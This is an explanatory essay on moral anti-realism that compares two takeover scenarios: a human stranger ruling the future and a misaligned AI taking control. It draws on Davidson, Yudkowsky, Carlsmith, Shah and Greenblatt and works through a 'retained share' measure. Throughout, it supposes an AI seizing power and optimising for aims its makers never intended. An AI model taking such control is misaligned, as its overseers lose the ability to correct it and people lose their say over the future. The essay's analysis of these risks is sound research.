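# Anti-realism and how far a stranger's human values are from an alien AI's

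## Whose standard of value, and which two outcomes are compared

People who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence worry about two ways a single agent could gain control of the future. An AI system could take power and pursue aims its makers never intended, or a person could use AI systems to take power and keep it. Tom Davidson (2025) asked which would be worse in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. Any answer needs a standard for ranking futures, and philosophers disagree about where such a standard comes from.

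The evaluator is the person who ranks the two outcomes. In one outcome, a single human whom the evaluator has never met, the ruler, holds lasting and nearly unchecked power over the future. In the other, a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, has taken control and holds that power. The evaluator knows only what can be inferred from the ruler being human and having come to rule. The comparison excludes elections, constitutions and a balance among many powers, though most people would prefer any of these to either outcome.

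This question is narrower than the one people usually ask about AI and the future. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, an online forum, one commenter observed that people tend to ask what it would take for the future to go extremely well by their own standards. The answer probably involves human control of AI, but that doesn't mean an average future under human control is better than an average future under AI control. A second commenter pointed out that averages may be the wrong comparison too. Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety should compare the worlds where the work barely failed with the worlds where it barely succeeded, and an AI that its makers only just failed to align is more likely to have kept some human values. "Misaligned AI" therefore covers a wide range, from a system with a slightly distorted idea of kindness to one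 with no goals a human would recognise.

### What anti-realism settles

Moral anti-realism is the view that no moral facts hold independently of anyone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides it into three branches. Noncognitivists think that moral judgements do not aim at truth. On their view, a person who calls theft wrong is expressing disapproval. Error theorists think that moral judgements do aim at truth but are never true, because the world contains nothing that could make them true. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but say these depend on what somebody thinks or feels. The entry's example is a diamond, which is carbon whatever anybody believes about it but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that price.

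From here on, "subjectivism" means the non-objectivist view that the attitudes of the person judging determine what is good, whether those are their current attitudes or the ones they would have after reflection. The encyclopedia entry instead reserves the word for a thesis about meaning, that "stealing is wrong" reports the speaker's disapproval. A supplement to the entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral subjectivism versus moral relativism*, uses it for any view that makes moral truth depend on minds.

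The supplement also explains why dependence on a mind and relativity to a speaker are separate. If "good" meant "approved of by Caesar", moral truth would depend entirely on Caesar's mind, yet it would be the same for every speaker. Tallness is relative, since a tall man may be a short basketball player, but nobody becomes tall because people think so. Anti-realism alone therefore does not give each evaluator their own standard. If Caesar's approval settled the matter, the evaluator would have to find out which of the two futures Caesar approved of. To rank the stranger and the AI by one's own values, one must also assume that one's own attitudes are the ones that count.

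Noncognitivists and error theorists deny that "the ruler's future is better" states a moral truth, but they can still say which future contains more of what they care about.

A moral realist would judge the same two futures by moral facts that hold regardless of what the evaluator, the ruler or the AI thinks. The realist would ask whether the ruler or the AI is more likely to discover those facts and act on them. An AI whose values seemed bizarre to the evaluator could be the better choice if the evaluator had been wrong about morality. Even if realism is true, both agents might fail, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, objective facts are the ones that everybody can be mistaken about.

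For the subjectivist, values are always judged by some evaluator's standard. This does not make all values equally good, because "equally good" is itself a judgment that depends on an evaluator's standard. By the standard of nearly any actual person, a ruler who fills the world with music is better than one who fills it with prisons.

Relativity also doesn't require the evaluator to be indifferent about who wins. "I have no business preferring my values" doesn't follow from "my values are only mine", though some people infer it. It expresses a further value, a kind of deference to other minds, which the evaluator may or may not hold. A cosmopolitan evaluator gives weight to what strange beings want for themselves, but that weight is part of the evaluator's own standard. Another evaluator could give strange beings no weight without making a factual error.

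We also can't infer from relativity how far apart any two agents' values are. A house can be worth different amounts to different buyers, but a seller who knows this still has to find out about two particular buyers to learn whether they will bid within a thousand pounds of each other.

So the ranking depends on ordinary facts, many of them hard to establish. Some are about the ruler, such as what this person would want once nobody could refuse them and whether they would care about anyone outside their own circle. Others are about the AI, such as whether its aims include anything a human would recognise and whether the minds it creates would feel anything. The rest are about what the evaluator values. Someone who cares only about the amount of pleasure in the universe will look for different things in the two futures from someone who also wants lives to be varied and free. Two evaluators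 could therefore agree on every fact about the ruler and the AI but rank the two futures in opposite orders, without either necessarily being mistaken.

### Measuring a future by the retained share

Some of the later arguments depend on how much better one future is than another, not only on which is better. For these, a useful measure is the retained share of a future, which is its worth to the evaluator divided by the worth of the future the evaluator would choose with the same power. Holding power fixed avoids penalising a ruler for failing to do what no ruler could do. Whether today's evaluator or a wiser, reflective version does the choosing is a question for later.

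An empty universe counts as 0, which matches common usage in the field. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) sets out the standard argument that AI threatens human existence. One step in that argument is that the outcomes AI systems pursue will probably be about as bad as an empty universe by human standards.

Numbers for worth can come from choices between gambles. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay about how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future ("eutopia"), defines them in this way. Eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting that other future for certain. The same device yields the retained share. Imagine that the evaluator can have the ruler's future for certain, or else a lottery that gives the evaluator's own best future with probability *p* and an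 empty universe otherwise. Raise *p* from zero until the evaluator no longer cares which they get. With the best future at 1 and the empty universe at 0, the lottery is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

so the retained share of the ruler's future is simply *p*.

Some futures are worse than nothing, and the measure has to allow for them. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises a related model for failing to do so. It objects that the model values the future as a product of factors between zero and one, which can never be negative, although people could quite easily produce a future that is worse than none. To value such a future, the evaluator needs a different lottery, which gives the best future with probability *q* and the bad future otherwise, and compares it with the certainty of an empty universe. If the evaluator is indifferent between the two, then *q* + (1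 − *q*)*r* = 0, so the bad future's retained share *r* is −*q*/(1 − *q*). For example, an evaluator who is indifferent when the best future has a 90% chance and the bad future a 10% chance values the bad future at −9. The scale therefore has no lower limit, and its upper limit is 1 provided the evaluator would choose well.

Suppose the future contains 100 units of resources, and the evaluator cares only about good lives, in direct proportion to the resources that support them. With full power, the evaluator would spend all 100 units on such lives. The ruler spends 30 units on them and 70 on monuments, to which the evaluator is indifferent, so the ruler's future has a retained share of 0.30. The AI spends 2 units on keeping people in comfort and 98 on something else to which the evaluator is indifferent, so its future has a retained share of 0.02. By the evaluator's standard, the ruler's future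 is far short of the best but fifteen times as good as the AI's.

Now suppose the ruler bears grudges and diverts 5 of the 70 units for monuments to keeping old enemies in torment. The evaluator counts a unit of torment as ten times as bad as a unit of good living is good. The ruler's share becomes (30 − 50)/100, or −0.20, so the AI's future is now the better one, even though the ruler still devotes fifteen times as much as the AI to the things the evaluator wants.

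Since the ruler is a stranger, the evaluator has to average over the people it might turn out to be. If some strangers are the monument-builder and the rest are the grudge-holder, the average stays above the AI's 0.02 until grudge-holders make up 56% of the pool. If the grudge-holder spends 50 units on torment rather than 5, the share of that future drops to −4.70, and it takes less than 6% grudge-holders to bring the average below the AI's. An evaluator could therefore expect to prefer nineteen strangers out of twenty to the AI and only narrowly prefer a stranger drawn at random. This distinction came up in the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's note, where a commenter complained that people took a title saying human takeover *might* be worse to mean that it would be worse in expectation. The text itself left the commenter thinking that human takeover was the better bet on average.

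The proportionality in this example is a strong assumption. Some people have saturating values, meaning that a limited amount of resources fully or nearly satisfies them. An evaluator who mostly wanted humanity to survive in comfort on one planet might give the AI's 2 units a share close to 1.

A future can be good even if it achieves only a small share of the possible value. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* gives the example of our own world with all its harm and pain removed. That world might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, but it would still be vastly better than the world today, and everyone in it would have real joy and freedom. An evaluator can therefore judge that a stranger would lose nearly all the achievable value and still think the stranger's future well worth having.

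Shares can also be multiplied by probabilities. Forethought's *Better Futures* values a rise of 20 percentage points in the chance of reaching a future 10% as good as it could be at 2% of the best feasible future. In the invented case, moving 20 percentage points of probability from the AI to the monument-builder would be worth 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.02), or 5.6% of the best future.

### Similar values, similar futures, and futures the evaluator likes

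People who compare the stranger with the AI often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether two agents have similar values, whether they would build similar futures, and whether the evaluator would like what they built.

Agents with similar values can want incompatible futures. In the essay *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Bob and Sally, two complete egoists who want the same good things, each only for themselves. A psychologist might describe them identically, yet by Sally's standard a future that Bob rules may have almost no value. Even if a survey found that humans have very similar desires, it would not settle whether one human would be content under another's rule.

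Agents with different values can sometimes accept the same future. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both can be satisfied if everything can be a red cube. But if there isn't enough energy to make everything both red and a cube, they will probably be in conflict. Whether different values lead to conflict depends partly on how scarce resources are and how hard each agent pursues its goals.

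How much an evaluator likes a future does not track its resemblance to other futures either. Two civilisations could have the same cities, libraries and conversations, except that in one of them nobody has any experiences. They would look identical from the outside, but many evaluators would give the one with experiences a high share and the other zero. A cosmopolitan evaluator might also be delighted by a galaxy of creatures leading lives that the evaluator would never have thought to design.

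Loose arguments about the choice often skip from one of these questions to the next. Someone might reason that because the ruler is human, the ruler's values must be like their own, and that they could therefore live with the future the ruler would create. Each step needs its own evidence, and so does each step in the matching argument about an AI that has learned to talk kindly.

### Yudkowsky's fragility thesis

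The best-known view is that the retained share falls almost at once as an agent's values move away from the evaluator's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes on the dangers of advanced AI, argued for this view in "Value is Fragile" (2009). His central claim, which Carlsmith quotes, is that any future not shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals and "metamorals" reliably and in detail will "contain almost nothing of worth". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals.

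Yudkowsky supported the claim with imaginary minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one piece. One lacks boredom, the human dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It finds the single best experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings that people prize but does not care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found a perfect lover or helped a friend, when it has done none of these things. The third values everything humans do except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but no conscious being enjoys them. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether this last kind of mind was possible.

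The thesis is more limited than its title suggests. He said only that there is more than one piece whose loss alone would ruin everything, not that this is true of every piece. The three imaginary minds score close to zero for the evaluator even though they share most of the evaluator's values. That result makes sense if the parts of value are multiplied together, so that a single zero makes the whole product zero. If they were added, a mind that lacked one part would still produce the value of the others.

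He also argued that a lost part of human values would not re-emerge. Human boredom, on his account, is a particular product of evolution. An efficient machine would explore its options for a while, settle on the best one it had found and repeat it indefinitely. It would not see this as a mistake, because it would judge its conduct by the goals it already had. One objection is that boredom is useful to a mind that must keep exploring and learning to stay ahead of its rivals, but this objection is much weaker in either of the outcomes compared here, where the ruler or the AI has no serious rivals left.

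Yudkowsky was arguing about non-human goal systems. His opponents thought that a superintelligent machine without human direction would produce something strange and wonderful, and his stock example of what it would produce instead was a universe of paperclips. But he also wrote that a good outcome would look like a galactic civilisation full of beings utterly unlike humans. In *In Praise of Boredom*, an essay from the same period, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and said that if an alien species had evolved just these, people might even want to be friends with it. By that test, an agent's qualities matter more than its origins.

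His thesis is that a future must inherit human morals to be good. He does not claim that any human in charge would be enough, or rank one human against another. Carlsmith has since asked whether the same reasoning implies that futures run by other people would also be bad. Grace doubts that examples with a whole component of value missing reveal much about values that are slightly off.

Writers comparing the stranger with the AI have considered three answers. The most common is that the stranger is much closer to the evaluator, because two humans share a kind of body, brain and social life that no AI has had. Carlsmith explores, without adopting, the bleaker answer that both are too far away and the evaluator would find almost nothing of worth in either future. Davidson leans towards the view that the AI could be closer, because its makers will have tried to train it on human ideals, whereas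 the sort of person who seizes absolute power is likely to fall well short of them.

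## The view that a human stranger is much closer

The stranger belongs to the evaluator's species, and Yudkowsky argues in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) that members of one species cannot have very different minds. A complex adaptation, such as a wing or an emotion, needs many genes that work together, and evolution has to add them one at a time. If gene B does nothing without gene A, B gives its carriers no reliable advantage until nearly everyone has A. Once both are common, a gene C that depends on them can spread too. Genes that many others depend on tend to stay the same, because a mutation that would improve one of them in isolation may stop the others from working.

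Yudkowsky gives the example of an adaptation that needs six interdependent genes, where 10% of the population carries each gene independently. The chance that an individual has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A carrier of one gene has a one in 100,000 chance of having the other five. So even if the complete adaptation doubled an individual's number of offspring, each gene would raise its carriers' average by only a thousandth of one per cent. An individual with all six genes would also pass on only about half of them to each child. Yudkowsky concludes that in a sexually reproducing species "complex adaptations are necessarily universal".

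People can still differ in ways that require only one or a few genes. All the birds of a species have wings, though some have slightly smoother feathers. Yudkowsky allows for complex differences only between the sexes. Men and women can have different emotional makeups where selection has pulled the two sexes in opposite directions, because neither sex can drive the other to extinction.

The anthropological record fits this account. Donald E. Brown compiled a list of traits so common that his fellow anthropologists hardly bother to report them, such as telling stories, making promises and becoming sexually jealous. People in every known culture also seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and to show them with the same facial expressions. Yudkowsky finds the expressions especially strong evidence because they look somewhat arbitrary. There is no obvious pressure for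 a smile to mean joy, yet no tribe has been isolated long enough to lose the expression. An AI doesn't share human ancestry, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to feel joy or jealousy.

Readers of the essay replied that evolution can maintain alternative traits. Some traits are advantageous only while they are rare, so they neither take over nor disappear. One commenter suspected that human personalities include several rare types of this kind. Another pointed out that gene B can spread when only 20% of the population carries gene A, provided B does no harm without it. B's advantage is then a fifth as large, which may be enough. But if a gene needs five partners, each at 20%, its advantage is only 1/3,125 as large. Given these replies, "necessarily" is too strong, but most of the argument still holds for complicated machinery.

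The larger gap in the argument is the step from shared emotional machinery to shared values. Two people can both feel loyalty and pity, but one of them may always put loyalty first when the two conflict. That difference in weight might take only a few genes or a particular childhood. People can also feel the same loyalty towards different groups. Yudkowsky told a commenter that his principle does not hold for human artefacts and ideas, because people can change many parts of a design at once. A new religion or ideology can therefore redirect existing emotions to new objects within a generation.

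One commenter added that whatever all humans share cannot settle a dispute between humans, since both sides already have it. But the evaluator is choosing between a human and an AI, so traits shared by all humans can distinguish the two. If the evaluator values joy and the AI has no conception of why anyone would, the stranger's capacity for joy counts heavily in the stranger's favour.

### How deep human disagreements go

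Differences in weight and object could still be large enough to ruin the stranger's future by the evaluator's standards. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people overestimate these differences. He wrote *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* (2018) in response to another blogger, Ozy, who had concluded that about half the country was evil by Ozy's own standard.

Many conflicts that look like conflicts of value may come from disagreements about facts. Alexander suggests that the men who hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001 could have shared all of his values. A person could kill for what they took to be the greater good if they believed that a strict form of Islam is literally true, that the West is destroying it, and that a spectacular attack would rouse oppressed people everywhere. Alexander doesn't claim to know that the hijackers reasoned this way, but he refuses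 to infer from what they did that they valued destruction for its own sake.

Foreign aid is a harder case because both sides say they are defending a basic principle. Some say that a country should spend its money only on its own citizens, while others, the cosmopolitans, say that foreigners count exactly as much. Alexander replies that almost nobody follows either principle to its conclusion. He has never heard cosmopolitans seriously propose moving most of the budget of Medicaid, the American health programme for the poor, to clinics in Africa, where a dollar goes much further. When the American government sent help to Japan after the Fukushima tsunami, he heard nobody complain that the money would be better spent at home.

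Alexander's explanation is that people start with a jumble of instincts, pick a principle that fits some of them and dismiss the rest as noise. Two men may each care more about their wives than about strangers, and each give a little money to Africa. One concludes that everybody matters equally and the other that those closest to us matter most, though they behave almost identically. Alexander also points to immigration, on which many Americans changed their minds within about a decade. He doubts that philosophy persuaded them, and thinks they had instincts on both sides all along and voiced different ones when it became convenient.

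If this is right, the evaluator should not dismiss a stranger for holding repellent opinions. Alexander, though, is describing people with little power. A principle that someone states but hardly acts on makes little difference when that person has a modest income and neighbours who would object, but a ruler could act on it completely. Two people who give the same small sum to charity today might build very different worlds if one of them gained the power to apply "those closest to us matter most" to everyone alive.

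Alexander also describes one disagreement he does consider fundamental. He and a former girlfriend agreed on nearly every political and social question, but she thought it good, even obligatory, to create extra happy people, and he did not. They debated this about a dozen times without getting any closer to agreement. He offers the story as a reason to relax about value differences, since he had one with someone he loved and perhaps has none with the hijackers.

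The same story is alarming when the choice is between rulers of the whole future. A ruler might keep ten billion people very happy using a billionth of the available resources and leave the rest untouched. An evaluator who agrees with Alexander about extra people might give this future a retained share close to 1. An evaluator who agrees with his former girlfriend, and who values happy lives in proportion to their number, would give it about one billionth. The two evaluators could be friends for years without discovering that they disagree about this.

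### Shared background without innate values

A person can believe that culture shapes most of human morality and still expect a human stranger's values to be closer to their own than an AI's. Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, defended this position in a 2024 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Matthew Barnett's post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). Barnett argued that unaligned AIs are not clearly worse than the alternatives by the standard of total utilitarianism, the view that the best future is the one with the most wellbeing in it.

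Shah began with a toy model. Suppose that a million different values are compatible with the moral concepts humans use, and that Shah's own is one of them. Humanity holds 1,000 of the million, including Shah's. If a future under human control gives each of these the same weight, then Shah's values get a weight of 1/1,000. Now let an unaligned AI hold *S* values drawn at random from the million. It has a chance of *S*/1,000,000 of holding Shah's, and gives them a weight of 1/*S* if it does. The expected weight is

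(*S*/1,000,000) × (1/*S*) = 1/1,000,000,

whatever *S* is. By Shah's standard, human control is a thousand times better, even though the model grants the AI the moral concepts of a human.

The result depends on humanity including Shah, whereas a stranger who ruled might hold any of the 1,000 human values. If each is equally likely and the ruler acts on only one, the expected weight on Shah's values is still 1/1,000, but 999 of the 1,000 possible rulers would give his values no weight.

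Shah built the model to show why someone with values would not want to draw new ones at random, and he didn't rely on these numbers. He said that the real degree of worry depends on how strongly the new values correlate with the old. He expects his values to correlate more with those of future humans than with those of an unaligned AI, because he shares more background with the humans. This could be true even if nobody is born with moral values, since some values may be useful in many human cultures but useless in a culture of AIs. For example, people grow old and raise children who stay helpless for years, so almost any human society has reasons to teach its members to look after the weak, which a population of programs that can copy themselves does not have.

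He also asked why any human is a utilitarian. If the only reason were that utilitarianism is simple to state in concepts that humans and AIs share, an AI might well arrive at it too. Shah thinks the explanation must include the fact that humans feel pleasure and pain and can share the feelings of others. He thinks an AI is unlikely to have this kind of empathy unless there is some particular reason for it, since most detailed guesses about an unfamiliar mind will be wrong. He allowed that among humans, the amount of empathy a person has may have little bearing on whether they become a utilitarian, because nearly everyone has some, but the difference between having some and having none could matter far more.

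Barnett replied that human values also change a great deal between generations. Shah agreed that a future generation devoted to war and slavery would be a bad outcome by his standard, but he thought this less likely than a comparable divergence in an AI.

His argument applies better to a human population than to a ruler. If people keep certain values because those values help them live among others who can refuse them or retaliate, absolute power removes the conditions that sustained those values. A ruler who grew up under ordinary conditions might keep the habits learned there for a lifetime. Over a much longer reign, the evaluator could take reassurance from the shared background only if the values had become part of the ruler's character or were partly innate.

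### Compassion, and people who lack it

Anti-realism leaves people free to prefer their own values, but some still feel uneasy doing so. The blogger nostalgebraist illustrated this worry with a soldier who knows that if he had been born across the border, he would be shooting at the men beside him. The soldier can only shoot at the enemy because he has no argument to offer them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered in 2024 that he accepts this description of his position and sees nothing wrong with it. If he had been born a sadist, he would value suffering, but he wasn't, and he values its absence. Learning that he could have had other values gives him no reason to drop the ones he has.

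A reader objected that nobody would sacrifice his life for a cause he considered arbitrary. Byrnes replied with a story about two fathers from different cultures who have never met. Their daughters have the same fatal disease, and there is only one dose of the medicine. Chance made each man the father of one girl and not the other, but both will fight for the dose. One might die to get it, and most people would admire him for that.

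The story is a good defence of taking sides, but it gives little reassurance about the stranger. Like Carlsmith's egoists Bob and Sally, the two fathers have similar feelings but want incompatible things. By the same reasoning, an evaluator may resist a human ruler as wholeheartedly as they would resist an AI. There has to be some further reason to count the stranger as being on the evaluator's side.

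For Byrnes this is mainly compassion. He thinks a future of AIs that did not value friendship, compassion or connection for their own sake would be bad, and he expects his ancestors back to the Pleistocene would agree. He does not think such a civilisation would have to fail. Companies cooperate without caring about one another's profits, because they have contracts, collateral and audited accounts. AIs could do the same, so success in dealing with others would not by itself make them kind. Byrnes argues that if nothing in an AI's code or training would make it value kindness for its own sake, we should expect it not to, though he calls this a very big "if". His own work concerns possible future systems that learn roughly as a brain does, and he believes nobody yet has a good technical plan for giving them the kindness that most humans already have.

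Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, has tested whether he cares about a ruler being human or about these particular traits. He compared handing the future to three different societies. The first is made up of humans much like us. The second is made up of humans whose genes make them want only to maximise the number of paperclips, however much they reflect. The third is made up of aliens who differ from us in almost every way but have something like altruism, pain, pleasure and moral reasoning, to about the same degree as we do. Greenblatt would be almost equally happy with the ordinary humans and the aliens, and quite unhappy with the paperclip-loving humans. If the aliens were considerably more altruistic than we are, he would prefer them to us.

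No real human loves only paperclips, but some do lack compassion. Byrnes treats sociopaths, who feel little guilt or sympathy, as near-proof that a mind can be highly capable without either. He has known two of them well, one of whom became head of research at a major university and occasionally held powerful government posts. He also recalls reading, though he isn't sure where, that attempts to teach sociopaths kindness by appealing to what is right only made them better at manipulating people.

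People who lack compassion are an awkward case for the argument from psychological unity. Yudkowsky's account can accommodate some of them, because it allows for a single mutation that disables a complex adaptation. Byrnes suspects, with low confidence, that a typical sociopath has a generally under-aroused body and brain, which could have many causes. If so, a person might have all the complicated machinery other people have and still feel no compassion because one general setting is too low. The stranger's values could then be very far from the evaluator's despite a very similar brain design. The evaluator does not know whether the ruler is such a person, and the way people gain absolute power may make it more likely.

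### A guess at the size of the difference

In the 2024 discussion of Barnett's post, a participant, apparently Greenblatt, also made a rare attempt to estimate how much closer humans are. He guessed that the future would lose a factor of 5 to 20 in value if other humans controlled it, and a factor of 20 to 100 if unaligned AI did. He measured value by what he would think good after long reflection, and he gave no calculation.

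Dividing 1 by each factor gives the share of value retained, 5–20% under human control and 1–5% under unaligned AI. The ranges meet at 5%, so under this guess humans might do no better than the AI. At the other extreme, humans retain 20% and the AI 1%. In a middle case, value falls by a factor of 10 under humans and about 45 under AI, leaving 10% and 2.2%. Human control is then roughly four and a half times as good. Moving from the AI to human control gains about 8% of the best future's value, and moving from human control to the evaluator's own choice would gain another 90%.

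Greenblatt did give reasons for expecting some gap. He thinks thoughtful humans would tend to come to hold views like his, whereas current training is likely to give AIs messy and specific values that leave out things he cares about. He also expects nearly all the value in the future to come from agents who deliberately try to create it. Even two agents who both want to create good experiences may disagree about which experiences are best, and one might easily get a hundred times less value from the same computing power, judged by the other's standard. This would explain why the guessed loss of value is so large for other humans.

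The guess concerns human control in general, and some of the reasons for it do not apply to a single ruler. Greenblatt imagines a world in which 10% of people, measured by wealth, want vast amounts of computing power for altruistic ends, and the other 90% want status. The status-seekers might compete for land on Earth or the most attractive stars and sell their computing power cheaply, so most of it would end up with the altruists. If the evaluator agreed with those altruists, the retained share could rise well above 10%. A single ruler would have nobody to trade with. If that ruler were a random member of this population, there would be a one in ten chance of getting an altruist, the only kind of ruler here who would use everything well.

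Selfishness also matters more with one ruler, because a selfish ruler could leave altruists with nothing. In a world with many owners, altruists keep their own resources whatever their selfish neighbours do. Greenblatt sets selfishness aside because humans and AIs may both turn out selfish, and compares only the altruistic part of each.

Expressing a loss as a factor also leaves out futures worse than an empty universe. Rulers without compassion could create such futures, which could affect the average much as the grudge-holders did. In the middle case, if their futures were as bad as the best future is good, only about 7% of possible rulers would need to lack compassion to bring the average stranger down to the AI's 2.2%.

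## The view that a stranger and an alien AI are both too far away

Greenblatt expects humans to do better than unaligned AI, yet even he guesses that control by other humans would lose most of the future's value. *An even deeper atheism* explores the possibility that it would lose nearly all of it. Carlsmith subtitled the essay "Who isn't a paperclipper?" A paperclipper was originally an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Carlsmith uses the word for any agent whose ideal future would be about as worthless as that to the person judging it. The atheism in the title is a refusal to trust anyone else with godlike power. Yudkowsky doesn't trust AIs with it but has some trust in humans, whereas the deeper atheist trusts only themselves.

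### The argument step by step

Carlsmith does not number his premises, but the argument has roughly this form:

1. Whoever controls the future will reshape it as thoroughly as possible to suit their own values.
2. Under optimisation that extreme, even a small difference between the controller's values and the evaluator's removes nearly all the value, and nobody has said how small a difference would be harmless.
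3. When agents reflect on their values, no moral fact pulls them towards the same answer.
4. Humans start with different values, and some of these differences would survive reflection.
5. So most people are paperclippers to one another.
6. A person's values also change over time, often for reasons that have nothing to do with argument.
7. So a person's later self is a paperclipper to that person too.

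The assumption of extreme optimisation comes from Yudkowsky's expectation that some agent will become far more capable than everyone else and arrange all the matter and energy it can reach to suit its goals. In the comparison, the stranger and the AI both already have this power, but they might not use it. A ruler who wanted a palace and a quiet life could leave the other galaxies alone, and then the argument would not apply.

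The best formal support Carlsmith has found for fragility is an idea called extremal Goodhart. If one way of scoring futures matches the evaluator's values and another is slightly wrong, the two scores rise and fall together among the futures people can ordinarily bring about. An extreme optimiser searches a far larger set of possibilities, where the correlation may break down. If it does, the evaluator can't use a future's score on the wrong scale, even the highest possible one, to predict its score on the right scale. The evaluator should then expect that future to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter and energy, which to most people is worth nothing.

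Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive. Anyone who relies on it still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. But the argument as he states it sets no minimum difference between the two sets of values, so it can't by itself show that the AI's values are too far away and the stranger's aren't. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but nobody has shown that these make their values similar enough.

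The claim about reflection comes from Yudkowsky's account of why an AI that behaves well in training might still go wrong. When a mind has false beliefs, its predictions fail, and the failures push it towards the truth. Unusual values aren't corrected in this way. A mind can make its values consistent, but there are many consistent sets, and which one it reaches depends on the values it started with. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, expects the first AI minds to be a tangle of makeshift parts whose final goals will depend on how each mind resolves its inner conflicts. Carlsmith points out that this description also fits people.

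### Human differences that might survive reflection

Carlsmith has friends who would accept futures that Yudkowsky thought were ruined because they lacked boredom or contact with reality. These include life in an experience machine, a device that gives people whatever experiences they like but cuts them off from the world. If these friends still felt the same way after reflection, they would be paperclippers by Yudkowsky's standard.

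Classical and negative utilitarians are another example. Classical utilitarians want as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They often think in the same style and belong to the same blogging communities. But with absolute power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it.

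Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might not agree closely enough. Carlsmith, who credits the example to Carl Shulman, imagines classical utilitarians disagreeing about which kind of pleasure is best. One group wants to turn the galaxies into "hedonium-1" and another into "hedonium-2", and each thinks the other would be wasting them. Carlsmith says people might deliberately reflect in ways that avoid such arbitrary splits, but he thinks this is a convenient assumption.

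The egoists Bob and Sally would still be in conflict even if they understood each other perfectly. People who favour their own family or community have a milder version of this problem. One hope is that such wants saturate, so that a ruler would soon have enough for friends and relatives and spend the rest on everyone else. Carlsmith asks why, if saturation can solve this problem for humans, someone couldn't build an AI whose wants saturate too.

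Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) explains how people can agree about almost everything and still want such different futures. People with strong arms usually have strong grips, so in ordinary life the word "strong" covers both, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Similarly, which countries are happiest depends on how happiness is measured. Scandinavian countries come first when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. Two people who learned the word "happy" from the same examples might disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica, yet agree about 99.9% of other cases and never notice that they have different concepts.

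Moral systems also agree about ordinary cases, because people built them to fit the same intuitions. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all say giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. Alexander calls the region where they agree "Mediocristan" and the region where they stop agreeing "Extremistan", terms he borrows from the writer Nassim Taleb. In Extremistan, he says, the utilitarian fills the universe with rats on heroin, the believer has everyone sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the rule-follower becomes a libertarian.

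He then admits that strength is a poor comparison, because a person with a record-breaking grip still has a strong arm, whereas the believer finds a universe of drugged rats "completely abominable", not second best. Alexander prefers to compare values to a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it makes no difference which line a passenger takes. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. The bleak conclusion about the stranger depends on values working like the trains. If they worked like grip and arm strength, a ruler who maximised a closely related value would produce a future that the evaluator still rated highly.

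AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* applies the same thought to people who use AI to gain power. A utilitarian and a Christian may both work to reduce poverty today. With much more control, the utilitarian might replace humans with systems that produce pleasure efficiently and know nothing of the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would consider the other's future a terrible loss. Since AI may give some people such control, the result could be catastrophic by most other people's standards. The two ideals are already far apart, so the argument doesn't depend on tiny differences being ruinous. It also supports a weaker conclusion, that many possible rulers would be disastrous, and AI Impacts grants that humans might largely agree after enough reflection.

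The believers and utilitarians in these stories follow one principle to the end, which few real people do. Alexander says that his own morality is something like an instruction to follow the Red Line and the Green Line at once, so past West Oakland, where the lines split, he would feel awful wherever he went. One of his readers took this as a reason to stay in the region where moral systems agree. A ruler with the same mixed feelings might stay there too, and would then not be the extreme optimiser that the argument requires. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that people mostly use moral theories to justify what they already feel like doing. If so, a newly powerful person whose theory demanded something monstrous might change the theory instead of carrying it out. Neither offers evidence about people who have actually held such power, but both give reasons to doubt that a ruler's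 stated philosophy would determine the whole future.

### From other people to one's later self

The reasoning also applies to one person at two different times. Carlsmith imagines someone who accepts it and concludes that nobody else can be trusted with the future. But that person might read a book, watch a documentary, fall in love or have indigestion, and end up with slightly different values. If small differences are ruinous, the person can't trust their later self any more than a paperclip-maximizing AI. They can trust only their present self, who will no longer exist by the time anyone can hand over power.

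A moral realist could treat some of these changes as discoveries. A woman who becomes kinder after watching a documentary may have learned something her earlier self got wrong. If there are no moral facts, her earlier self can approve of the change only if it fits a standard she already held, such as a wish to be moved by the sight of suffering. Most people have such wishes, and few regard their own growth as a disaster. An evaluator who would let a slightly changed self rule has already accepted that some differences in values are harmless.

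One commenter didn't trust even their present self. They wrote that power corrupts and that they had no idea how to reflect well except among equals. For this commenter, the best future isn't whatever they would choose with absolute power, so that choice can't be the benchmark for judging the stranger or the AI.

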